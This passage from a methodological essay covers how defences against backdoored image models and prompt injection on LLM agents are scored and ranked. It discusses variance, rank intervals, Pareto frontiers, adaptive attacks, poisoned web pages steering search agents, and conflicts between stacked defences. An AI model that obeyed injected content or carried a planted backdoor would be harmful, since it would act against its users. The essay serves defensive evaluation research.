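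The sample of clean data can matter just as much. Fine-mixing is a defence for language models that moves the weights part of the way back to their values before the attack, then fine-tunes the result on clean examples. Xu and colleagues ran it with three different draws of 2,000 clean examples. It removed the backdoor every time, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose by 0.45 points with the first draw, fell by 8.60 with the second and rose by 0.70 with the third. Someone reporting only one of these runs could have described the defence as harmless or as very damaging.

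Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much each source of variation contributes to differences in benchmark results. They used five ordinary tasks, including CIFAR-10 classification, and varied one source at a time, usually over 200 training runs. Redrawing the data had the largest effect. The initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the examples or the search for good settings such as the learning rate.

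Many researchers change only the initial weights when they repeat an experiment, so they miss the largest source of variation, which is the sampling of data. None of the five tasks involved a defence, and each source's share of the variation may be different for backdoors. Still, the poisoned images and the defender's clean set are both samples of data, so there is little reason to expect their effect to be small.

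The size of the test set also limits precision. An accuracy of 94% on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.24 points. In *DefenseComposer*, one pair of agent defences completed 77.5% of 40 benign tasks, a rate with a standard error of about 6.6 points. Repeating the test on the same 40 tasks doesn't remove this uncertainty, because another 40 tasks might be easier or harder.

### One run or ten

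Suppose two defences have true scores that differ by 1 point, and each score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. If we run each defence once, the difference between their scores has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.83. If that difference is normally distributed, the worse defence comes out ahead 36% of the time.

With ten runs of each defence, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages is 2.83 ÷ √10, or 0.89, and the chance of ranking the two in the wrong order is 13%. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 22 runs of each.

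BackdoorBench's public leaderboard has one run for each entry. Suppose those entries also had a standard deviation of 2 points on DER's 0 to 100 scale. An average over four attacks, as in the earlier table of twelve defences, would then have a standard deviation of 1. Neural Cleanse led fine-pruning by 0.31 points in that table. If that were the true gap, a new set of runs would reverse the order 41% of the time. New runs would not reverse ANP's 22-point lead over Neural Cleanse.

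### Why the top entry usually looks better than it is

Suppose sixteen defences all have a true score of 70, and their scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2. If we run each once, the highest score will be about 73.5 on average, and the defence that got it will appear to lead. If we run that defence again, its new score will average 70.

When the true scores differ, the effect is smaller but in the same direction. The winner usually owes its place to both quality and luck, and the more entries there are, the more luck it is likely to have had. The same thing happens if an engineer tries fifty settings of a single defence and reports the best result. If all fifty were equally good, the best score would be about 4.5 points too high. New runs that played no part in choosing the winner would give a fair estimate.

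Bouthillier and colleagues simulated how often common ways of comparing two methods give the wrong answer. Researchers often accept a new method if its lead is about as large as the typical published improvement, which in these tasks was about two standard deviations. With a single run of each method, this rule gave false alarms about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real, worthwhile improvements. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold cut false alarms to below 5% but raised the share of missed improvements to about 90%. The averages were precise, but most of the real differences were smaller than the threshold.

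More runs also help less if they share something. Let V be the variance of a single result and ρ the average correlation between results. The variance of an average over k runs is then

V ÷ k + ρV × (k − 1) ÷ k

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second does not. With a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.25, ten runs bring the standard deviation of the average down to 1.14, compared with 0.63 if the runs were uncorrelated, and no number of runs can bring it below 1. An evaluator who trains one backdoored model and runs the defence on it ten times has this problem, because all ten results depend on the same model.

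The best remedy is to vary everything in every run, including the search for settings, but that is slow. On the tasks that Bouthillier and colleagues studied, 100 such runs took 1,070 hours, while searching for the settings once and varying everything else took 21 hours. On most of the tasks, the shorter method came much closer to the full procedure than changing only the initial weights did, and it took no longer than changing only the weights.

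### Comparing defences on the same models

Testing two defences on the same models helps compare them. If one model has a backdoor that is hard to remove, both defences will probably score badly on it. Subtracting one score from the other, model by model, removes this shared variation.

If the two defences in the earlier example are tested on the same models and their scores have a correlation of 0.75 across models, the standard deviation of the difference falls from 2.83 to 1.41. The order is then wrong 24% of the time with one model and about 1% with ten, compared with 36% and 13% when the defences are tested on separate models.

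Pairing makes estimates more precise only if the two results are positively correlated. Xu and colleagues gave each backdoored model and its clean counterpart the same random seed, but this didn't make their estimates more precise. The seed fixed the order of the data but did not make the two models alike.

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend counting how often one method beats the other over many pairs of runs, rather than comparing averages, and calculating a confidence interval for that share. They accept the lead if the whole interval is above 50% and its upper end is above 75%. The first condition rules out chance, and the second rules out real leads that are too small to matter. However, a wide interval from a few runs meets the second condition easily. The 75% threshold is a convention that worked well on their five tasks. In their simulations, the method had a false alarm rate of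 about 5% and missed about 30% of worthwhile improvements.

With enough runs, the 1-point lead in the example would fail this test if each defence had its own models, because the better defence would win only 64% of the time. If the defences shared models, the better one would win 76% of the time and the lead would pass.

### A range of ranks

A leaderboard requires many comparisons. Sixteen defences form 120 pairs, and if all sixteen were equally good, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would still produce about six false differences. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so the difference between any two defences would have to be significant at about the 0.04% level. Bouthillier and colleagues note that such corrections become very strict as entries are added. In a contest with hundreds of entries, the choice of winner will inevitably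 be partly arbitrary.

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) uses pairwise tests to give each entry a range of ranks. For defences, with rank 1 the best, the method has three steps.

1. For each pair, take the differences between their scores on the same models and test whether the average difference could be due to chance.
2. For each defence, correct for the number of comparisons it takes part in. They use Holm's method, which compares the smallest of K probabilities with the threshold divided by K, the next with the threshold divided by K − 1, and so on, and stops at the first failure.
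3. Count the defences that are clearly better and those that are clearly worse.

A defence's best possible rank is one more than the number of clearly better defences. Its worst possible rank is the total number of defences minus the number of clearly worse ones. For example, if a list has twelve defences, and 2 are clearly better than the one being ranked and 6 are clearly worse, its rank is from 3 to 6.

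A common alternative is bootstrapping, which redraws the runs at random many times and records how each rank varies. In simulations where some entries were exactly tied, bootstrap ranges contained the true ranks 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the ranges from pairwise tests. Neuhof and Benjamini also applied their method to public votes on 45 language models. The resulting ranges matched those the voting site publishes for about half the models and were wider for the rest.

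The guarantee applies to each defence separately. It doesn't cover a defence chosen because it finished first, since that choice favours defences that got lucky. The ranges also reflect only the variation in the data used to calculate them. If an evaluator compares two defences image by image after one run of each, the ranges will be too narrow because they leave out the randomness of training.

### Close scores in the backdoor tests

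Repeated runs can support fine distinctions. Xu and colleagues tested five defences against BadNets with their own code and used the thirteen runs in which all five removed the backdoor. (The two versions of fine-pruning switch off different shares of the network.)

| Defence | DER |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.9741 |
| NAD | 0.9679 |
| Fine-pruning, 30% | 0.9632 |
| Fine-pruning, 40% | 0.9582 |
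| Fine-tuning | 0.9522 |

Neighbouring defences in the ranking have scores only about 0.005 apart, but the differences were consistent enough to be statistically significant for all ten pairs after correction for multiple comparisons.

The results changed when the researchers subtracted the clean twin's loss from the reported loss and used only the remainder in the score. The five scores then lay within 0.003 of one another, and only three of the ten pairs passed. A ranking's stability therefore depends on how the score is calculated as well as on the number of runs.

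In another version, they used the twin's loss as the damage term and included a fourteenth run, in which NAD had left an ASR of 13.8%. Without that run, NAD was ahead of 30% fine-pruning by 0.0037. With it, the two scored 0.9634000 and 0.9633964, a difference of 0.0000036. Sorting by score would still rank one above the other, even though changing one of the 140,000 test predictions behind each average would change DER by about that much.

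Three of the 28 pairs changed order after the correction to the WaNet schedule (fine-tuning and NAD, fine-pruning and I-BAU, and fine-pruning and SAU). None of these pairs differed consistently from run to run, so simply repeating the runs might have reversed them too. The swaps are therefore poor evidence that the schedule changes the ranking.

### The same defence in another set-up

Other differences are far too large to be noise. With BackdoorBench's code, the average attack success rate against BadNets was 1.5% after fine-tuning and 1.4% after NAD. With Xu and colleagues' code, and the same learning rate, number of recovery passes and share of clean data given to the defender, it was 36.9% after fine-tuning and 48% after NAD.

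The cause was how the attacker had trained the model. BackdoorBench trains for 100 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.01, while the researchers had used 40 passes at 0.1. When they rebuilt three backdoored models with BackdoorBench's recipe, both defences worked again and left about 2%. Changing only the learning rate was not enough, since fine-tuning then left 13% and NAD 44%. Three models per recipe is a small sample, but the gap is large. A defender who downloads a model usually has no say in how it was trained.

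### A review of 183 papers

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers evaluate backdoor defences in 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences. Researchers had tested about 58% of the defences against an attacker who adapts to them (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). Over 73% of the evaluations used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The most common test attacks were BadNets and Blended, both from 2017.

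Many of the papers lack the measurements needed for a composite score. About 48% of those at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences reported clean accuracy. Some of the others propose detectors, for which accuracy loss may not apply, but many do not give enough information to calculate a DER. Only about 5% reported running time, so a cost term could be calculated for hardly any of them.

The researchers then tested 15 defences themselves, using the default settings in each defence's code. They used three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K), five attacks, four poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, and four networks. ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 are convolutional networks, which start with small patches of an image and combine them. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which relates all parts of the image to one another from the start. The 2,798 successful runs took more than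 170 days of computing.

### Different leaders on different datasets

| Dataset | Best results | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PDB, then NAD | about 99% (PDB) | below 10% (PDB) |
| CIFAR-100 | NAD, then PDB | mid-60s to mid-70s on convolutional networks (NAD) | about 25% (NAD) |
| ImageNet-1K | Metasift | 66% to 80% | at most 1% |

PDB has the defender plant a harmless backdoor during training to counteract the attacker's. NAD repairs a trained model by making it imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself. Both did well on the two smaller datasets, but on ImageNet PDB failed outright and NAD severely reduced accuracy. Metasift, which works on the training data before training starts, was the only defence that both stopped the attacks and kept the model accurate on ImageNet.

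Nobody would have chosen Metasift from the CIFAR-100 results alone. With Metasift, clean accuracy was about 12% even when none of the training images were poisoned. When 20% were poisoned, accuracy was 9.1% and the ASR was 68.3%.

Results also depend on the network and the trigger. On CIFAR-100, a defence called Trap and Replace (TR) cut the ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on the vision transformer. NAD and PDB cut the ASR of simple patch and overlay attacks on CIFAR-100 to 1% or less, with an accuracy of 60% to 70%. Against Narcissus, however, which poisons images without changing their labels, TR offered the best compromise, with an ASR of about 22% and an accuracy of about 53%. Metasift and another defence, AIBD, got lower ASRs but left accuracy in single digits.

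Most of the results come from single runs. Across ten repeats of one setting, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half. The order of NAD and PDB on CIFAR-100 is therefore uncertain. Chance, however, can't plausibly explain why a defence has 12% accuracy on one dataset and about 70% on a harder one.

The default settings are a more likely explanation. The researchers didn't tune any defence to a new dataset, and they acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. The results therefore show that rankings of untuned defences don't carry over from one dataset to another. A defender with the time to tune each candidate might find smaller differences. Tuning against an unknown attack is difficult, though, because the defender can't measure the ASR.

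### Different leaders at different poisoning rates

The review also gives averages for each poisoning rate on CIFAR-100. At a given rate, all the defences start from the same undefended models, so ranking them by clean accuracy minus ASR gives the same order as DER, apart from the effects of missing runs and DER's "max" terms. The table shows clean accuracy minus ASR, in points, for four of the defences.

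| Images poisoned | NAD | PDB | TR | Metasift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.1 | 30.3 | 28.5 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 31.3 | 28.1 | 37.1 | −10.4 |
| 5% | 41.3 | 40.2 | 35.4 | −35.3 |
| 20% | 37.1 | 39.8 | 30.9 | −59.2 |

NAD leads at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 5%, TR at 1% and PDB at 20%. Some of the leads are small enough to be due to chance. Metasift is far behind at every rate, and falls further behind as the poisoning increases.

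The jump between 1% and 5% is odd because NAD and PDB do better when more of the data is poisoned. The mix of attacks probably explains it. Narcissus poisons images from only one class, and each class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100, so the attack can't reach the two higher rates. The averages in the top two rows would then include an attack that NAD and PDB handle badly and TR handles fairly well, while the bottom two rows leave it out. If so, the choice of attacks causes part of the apparent effect of the poisoning rate.

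### Measuring how much a defence varies

To measure how consistent a defence is, Abad and colleagues propose the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). For each combination of attack, network and poisoning rate, they average the ASR over the datasets, then measure how far each dataset is from that average:

MADS = average of |ASR on one dataset − mean ASR over all datasets|

The outer average covers all datasets and all combinations. Suppose a defence leaves an ASR of 5% on one dataset, 20% on another and 80% on a third. The mean is 35%, the distances from it are 30, 15 and 45 points, and MADS is 30. A lower MADS means more consistent protection.

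A low MADS doesn't mean good protection, because a defence that leaves an ASR of 90% on every dataset scores a perfect 0. MADS also leaves out accuracy. In the review, only TR, I-BAU and PDB scored close to 0. On ImageNet, TR and I-BAU reduced accuracy to almost nothing, which also keeps the ASR low. PDB failed on ImageNet, so its score presumably covers only the two easier datasets.

A range of ranks can also show how well a defence might do on a new dataset. Neuhof and Benjamini first find each entry's range on every dataset in a test. They then combine these ranges, dropping some of the most extreme endpoints when there are enough datasets, into one that should contain the entry's rank on another dataset of the same kind. They tried this on 44 prediction models over 51 tabular datasets. Two of the best models had the same overall range, although one had wide ranges on most datasets and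 the other had narrow ranges on some and wide ranges on others.

Three datasets are too few for this method to give a strong guarantee. If a fourth dataset is drawn at random from the same source as the first three, a defence's rank on it is equally likely to be the lowest, second, third or highest of the four. The range of the first three ranks therefore contains the new one only half the time. Allowing 5% for errors in the measured ranks lowers the guarantee to 45%. With the same allowance, guaranteeing 85% takes 19 datasets. Even 45% would be too optimistic for MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, because the reviewers chose them for their differences in difficulty rather than at random.

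Bouthillier and colleagues describe another option for tests with few datasets, which is to count one method as better than another only if it wins on every dataset. By that rule, none of the 15 defences in the review beats all the others.

### Averages and missing runs

A defence can have the highest average score across datasets without being the best on any of them. The invented scores below use DER's 0 to 100 scale, where doing nothing scores 50.

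| | Small dataset | Medium dataset | Large dataset | Average of finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 95 | 72 | 55 | 74.0 |
| G | 80 | 90 | 58 | 76.0 |
| H | 70 | 75 | 86 | 77.0 |
| K | 88 | 84 | 78 | 83.3 |
| T | 92 | did not finish | did not finish | 92.0 |

K has the highest average of the four defences that finished everything, although F, G and H each beat it on one dataset. K is therefore a sensible choice for an operator who doesn't know what data the model will face, but one who does know should ignore the average and choose F, G or H.

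T's first place has no such justification and depends on how we treat its two failed runs. F beats T on the only dataset that T completed, and T has the highest average only because it failed on the two datasets where scores were generally lower. We could instead give each failed run a score of 50, because the operator still has the undefended model when a defence can't finish. T's average then falls to 64.0, and K comes first. If we compare the defences only on datasets that all of them completed, just the small dataset remains, and F wins.

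In the review by Abad and colleagues, many ImageNet runs timed out after 10 or 24 hours, and some failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. PDB, AIBD and a defence called Compatibility Clustering all had runs that did not finish within 10 hours. These failures are concentrated in the hardest settings, so averaging only the finished runs makes the slowest defences look better than they are. Adding a cost term to the score doesn't fix this if the term uses the average time of finished runs, because that average also leaves out the slowest runs.

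Evaluators can also create a false winner by leaving out runs in which the defence finished but didn't work. In Xu and colleagues' own tests, fine-tuning with a low learning rate removed the backdoor in two of eight runs, while fine-tuning with a higher rate removed it in all eight. In the successful runs, the low rate lowered accuracy by an average of 1.17 points and the higher rate by 4.28, so the low rate looks much better if the failed runs are left out.

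## What should be reported beside or instead of a single score?

Most of the errors described so far are visible in the separate measurements but not in the combined score. For example, a DER of 0.5 can belong to a model that the defence left unchanged or to one that it ruined. The four main alternatives to a single score are to report the separate measurements, show which defences no other defence dominates, set minimum requirements and rank the defences that meet them, or calculate a different score for each kind of deployment.

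### Printing the measurements separately

A table with one column for each measurement loses the least information and can show distinctions that a single score would blur. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests safety filters for robots and other agents that act on their surroundings, separately reports how often the filter lets a malicious instruction through and how often the harm then happens. The second figure is typically lower, because the agent may fail to carry out the instruction.

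The drawback is that such a table doesn't rank the defences. Readers have to weigh the results themselves, and two readers may arrive at different rankings without knowing why. The researchers in two recent studies deliberately accepted this drawback.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) tests ten defences against the extraction of language models. Three look for suspicious queries, three alter the answers so that a copy trained on them will be worse, three hide a signal in the answers that should later identify a copy, and one checks whether a suspect model descends from the original. The paper gives no overall defence score because these are different goals, and merging the measurements would obscure what each defence achieves.

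One of their results, for a defence called Radioactivity that hides a signal in a model's answers, shows the problem. A copy trained on those answers had an accuracy of 58.05%, against 58.29% for a copy trained on unprotected answers, so the defence did almost nothing to prevent copying, which it isn't meant to do. When the attacker translated the answers into French and back before training, the signal became weaker, but the copy's accuracy also fell to 48.62%. This counts as a success for the attacker if the score is based on the signal, but for the owner if it is based on the copy's quality. The refusal to combine the two seems right here, because an owner who wants evidence for a lawsuit has little use for a slightly worse copy, and there is no sensible general rate for weighing one against the other.

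In the other study, *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (September 2026), Bi, Wang and colleagues planted web pages praising invented brands and counted how often search agents that had seen the pages recommended those brands. The defence was a prompt urging caution. Across ten agents, it raised token use by an average of 24.5% and made every agent's answers under attack less useful, but its benefit varied widely. Averaged over three levels of attack, the share of cases in which Kimi-K3 was fooled fell from 35.2% to 18.0%. For GPT-5.6-sol, it fell only from 42.6% to 41.8%, while token use rose by 28%.

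With the prompt in place, Kimi-K3 was the most robust agent and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave the most useful answers, so neither dominated the other. Bi and colleagues concluded that robustness, utility and cost should remain separate criteria. The lack of a dominant agent is a weaker reason for separating them than the one in the extraction study, because somebody still has to choose among the undominated options, and that choice depends on the weights.

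### Pareto frontiers

A Pareto frontier is the set of options that no other option dominates. An evaluator can discard everything else without choosing any weights.

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) used frontiers to compare combinations of prompt-injection defences. It tested five stacks of four defences, drawn from 13 defences in all, and every smaller stack that could be made by removing defences without reordering the rest. Including the undefended agent, this made 66 variants. Each was tested on the same 40 benign tasks and 240 attacked runs, using stock attacks. Only five variants are on the frontier for benign tasks completed and attack success rate (ASR).

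| Variant | Benign tasks completed | ASR | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | 92.5% | 11.2% | 1.29× |
| Delimiters and CommandSans | 82.5% | 2.1% | 2.83× |
| Delimiters and ToolFilter | 77.5% | 0.4% | 0.60× |
| PIGuard and ToolFilter | 60.0% | 0.0% | 0.71× |
| PIGuard and TaskShield | 60.0% | 0.0% | 2.10× |
| No defence (not on the frontier) | 80.0% | 13.3% | 1.00× |

Delimiters marks where untrusted text begins and ends, and CommandSans deletes text that looks like a command. ToolFilter restricts which tools the agent can use, and TaskShield checks each tool call before it happens. Delimiters and ToolFilter together saved tokens in earlier examples. The four-defence stack that completed 2 of 40 benign tasks is not on the frontier, because both PIGuard pairs match its ASR of 0.0% and complete 60% of the tasks. A reader can therefore reject the stack without deciding how much 0.4 points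 of ASR is worth.

A frontier becomes less helpful as the number of measurements grows. Once tokens count as well, ten variants are undominated, including the undefended agent.

The frontier also depends on how the evaluator measures security. Chen and colleagues also measured the share of attacked runs in which the attack succeeded or the agent called any tool that can change something outside the agent, such as one that sends messages. If this broader measure replaces ASR, the frontier for security, benign tasks and tokens has 19 variants, only seven of which were on the ASR frontier. One of the new variants is a stack that completes only 10% of benign tasks.

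The four-defence stack qualifies under the broader measure because that measure also counts tool calls that the user asked for, so an agent that does nothing gets a perfect result. When the researchers repaired the stack, it completed 35% of benign tasks instead of 5%, and its ASR stayed at 0.0%. But the broader measure rose from 0.0% to 12.5%, because the agent was again making tool calls that the user had asked for. ASR is the better choice for this comparison, although it misses harmful actions that fall short of the attacker's exact goal.

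Small differences that may be due to chance can also determine which defences are on a frontier. With delimiters and ToolFilter together, the agent completed 31 of the 40 benign tasks, one fewer than with no defence. On 40 new tasks, it completed 25 with the pair and 31 with no defence, so the loss in completion rate grew from 2.5 to 15 percentage points. Some decline was likely because the pair had stood out among 66 variants partly due to its good first result.

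### Minimum requirements, then one measurement

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide for engineers, Ng (2022) calls it unnatural to combine accuracy and running time in one formula. Ng suggests setting an acceptable running time, say 100 ms, and then choosing the most accurate classifier within that limit. Given three classifiers with accuracies of 90%, 92% and 95% and running times of 80, 95 and 1,500 ms, this rule picks the second. The rule extends to more quantities by setting limits on all but one and ranking the classifiers that meet those limits by the remaining quantity.

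Suppose an operator requires an attack success rate of at most 1% and completion of at least 70% of benign tasks. Only two of the 66 variants in *DefenseComposer* qualify: Delimiters with ToolFilter, and Spotlighting with TaskShield. If the operator then ranks them by token use, the first pair comes out ahead because it uses 0.60 times as many tokens as the baseline, while the second uses 1.63 times as many.

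As with any gate, a defence gains nothing under this method by exceeding the minimum. Whether it passes can also depend on the model. The winning pair completed 77.5% of the tasks with Gemini-2.5-Flash, but 62.5% with Qwen-Max and 67.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it would fail the 70% requirement with the latter two.

Sometimes no defence meets the requirements. *PISmith* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker against prompt-injection defences, found no defence that both resisted the attacker and kept the model useful on average across 13 benchmarks. In such cases, an evaluator should report that none passed rather than lower the requirements until one does.

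### A score for each deployment

Rahman and colleagues let the operator set the weights in their six-term objective. They suggest that the operator of a high-assurance financial workflow would put more weight on attack success and harm. The operator of a customer-support agent that can't do anything irreversible might put more on utility and speed. An evaluator could therefore publish several scores, each weighted for a named deployment.

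The next table does this for the *DefenseComposer* results. R is again how many points of utility one point of ASR is worth, and the best variant is the one with the lowest expected loss, excluding running costs. The three deployments are invented.

| Deployment | Tasks with an attack | Harm per attack, in failed tasks | R | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking meetings | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | Delimiters |
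| Customer support | 1 in 100 | 500 | 5.1 | Delimiters and ToolFilter |
| Making payments | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 101 | PIGuard with ToolFilter or TaskShield |

A table with a separate score for each scenario is more useful than one score with compromise weights, because readers can look for the row closest to their own case. But there is no longer a single winner, and a vendor can advertise only a scenario where its product came first. The evaluator also has to choose the scenarios.

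Extreme weights also make small errors matter more. The result for payments depends on the difference between ASRs of 0.4% and 0.0%, which is one successful attack in 240 runs. When Chen and colleagues designed attacks for complete stacks, the ASR of Delimiters and ToolFilter rose to 8.0%. They didn't test either PIGuard pair against such attacks, so this table is not a sound basis for choosing a defence for a payments agent.

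### The case for keeping a number

The best argument for a single score is that somebody will choose a defence anyway, and without a formula nobody else can inspect the weights behind that choice. A written formula lets a colleague who thinks 0.6 is too much weight for mitigation try 0.4 and see what changes.

A single number also makes tuning faster. If it ranks the wrong system first, Ng advises changing the metric. For example, a cat-picture classifier might have the highest accuracy but occasionally let pornographic images through. The team should then penalise that mistake heavily and carry on with the new metric.

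The strongest case against a single score is a short proof in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026). Suppose a score is a weighted average of several qualities, each between 0 and 1, and one critical quality has weight w. A system that scores 0 on the critical quality and 1 on everything else gets 1 − w. It ranks above a system that scores b on every quality whenever b is below 1 − w. With a weight of 0.6 on mitigation, a defence that stops no attacks can score 0.4 and beat one that scores 0.3 on everything. Such pairs exist even when the weight is 0.99.

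The paper concludes from this that a score can rank systems that have met the requirements, but shouldn't decide whether they meet them. This answers most of the objection, because an evaluator can set minimum requirements first and then use a weighted score to compare the systems that meet them. People can still quote the score and ignore the requirements.

### Choosing defences to combine

The *DefenseComposer* results show why an operator who wants two defences can go wrong by installing the top two from a ranking. By DER, ToolFilter ranks twelfth of the 13 defences when each is used alone, because the agent completes only 52.5% of benign tasks. Yet ToolFilter with Delimiters has the second-highest DER of all 66 variants. FocusAgent, which extracts the text relevant to the task, and SandwichPrevention, which repeats the user's instructions, both rank in the top four alone, but together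 they have a DER of 0.46, which is worse than using no defence.

Defences can interfere with each other. Chen and colleagues examined the 38 benign tasks that the four-defence stack failed and attributed 30 of the failures to interactions between the defences. In a separate test of two of them, Spotlighting and CommandSans, an agent had to copy the title "Help me" into a file. CommandSans normally ignores text shorter than eight characters, but Spotlighting had already added markers that made the title long enough to clean. CommandSans then deleted "Help" as a command, and the agent wrote "me". Running CommandSans first fixed the problem.

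Def\Con, a set of checks for conflicts between defences, can narrow the choice with little effort. The earlier success counts overstate how well the simpler rule of using defences at different stages works. When Duddu, Zhang and Asokan gave compatible and conflicting combinations equal weight in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024), that rule did worse than chance, while Def\Con was still right at least 86% of the time.

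Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of defences directly in *Landseer*. They began with 35 published defences, but 11 had no public code, and only 14 ran and gave consistent results. They tested 11 defences in over 700 combinations on CIFAR-10. Many results agreed with earlier work, but they found conflicts in three pairs that Def\Con had rated compatible. One pair was adversarial training and fingerprinting, a way to recognise stolen copies of a model. Differences in the techniques and test set-ups may explain some of the disagreement.

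Order also mattered in *Landseer*. Outlier removal and watermarking can both act on the training data, and swapping their order changed watermark detection by more than 5%, likely because an outlier filter discards the watermarked examples if it runs second. Some of the smaller conflicts may be noise, since the researchers counted any change above 2% as interference but accepted differences of up to 3% as normal variation when they reproduced published results.

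Language models have the same difficulty. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, applied pairs of defences to six models, one after the other, with each defence in a pair serving a different goal (safety, privacy or fairness). In 57 of 144 ordered pairs, the second defence worked but weakened the first. They measured the damage with

share of the first gain undone = later rise in the first risk ÷ earlier fall in that risk

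In a small Llama model, safety training cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from about 65% to 46.7%. A privacy defence then raised it to 51.0%, undoing 23% of the gain. Another privacy defence undid 31%, but applying it before the safety training did no harm to privacy. The count of 57 somewhat overstates the problem, because in 26 of those cases the second defence undid less than a tenth of the first defence's gain. Each combination also had only one training run.

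Rankings of single defences don't show how defences perform in combination, so a defender who plans to install two has to test them together, in the order they will run.

### A reporting procedure

The following steps go in order, and each prevents a particular kind of wrong ranking.

1. Fix the threat and the weights before running any tests. Write down what the attacker knows and can change, what counts as success, the reference amounts, the weights and any minimum requirements. This stops an evaluator from choosing weights afterwards that put a favoured defence first.

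2. Include "no defence" as an entry. In *AutoDojo*, the stock attack succeeded against an undefended agent based on Claude-Haiku-4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so every defence looked excellent. The extra entry prevents a defence from getting credit for a weak attack or a resistant model, and shows when the top-ranked defence is worse than nothing.

3. Use the strongest adaptive attack available, and aim it at the complete set of defences. TaskShield with CommandSans had an ASR of 0.0% in the main *DefenseComposer* test and 11.0% against attacks designed for the pair. The four-defence stack had 8.0%, no better than Delimiters and ToolFilter, despite completing far fewer tasks in the main test. Without this step, a defence can rank first merely because it obstructs one stock attack.

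4. Run the defence on a clean model, trained in the same way but never attacked. Otherwise a badly trained baseline can make damage look like an improvement. For agents, run the benign tasks with no attack present.

5. Record the costs with and without the defence, on the same hardware and the same model. When *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* collected the published costs of such defences, the list mixed task percentages, multiples of token use and lost utility, because the original papers did. Comparable records prevent an unmeasured cost from counting as zero.

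6. Repeat the whole experiment, including the training, and report the runs that failed or didn't finish. Test the leading defence again on new tasks. This keeps a lucky run, or an average that leaves out the hard cases, from deciding the winner.

7. Print every measurement that went into the score. A harmless but useless defence can then no longer pass for an effective but destructive one, and readers can apply their own weights.

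8. Sweep the weights over the range that somebody would defend, and say where the order changes. If a small change in one weight would reverse the top two, readers need to know.

9. State ties, and give a range of ranks where the runs can't separate the defences. By DER, Delimiters with CommandSans leads the 66 variants with 0.556, and Delimiters with ToolFilter is next with 0.552. If the second pair had completed one more of the 40 benign tasks, it would have come first. The leader also uses nearly five times as many tokens, so an evaluator who reports a tie gives the operator a good reason to choose the cheaper pair.
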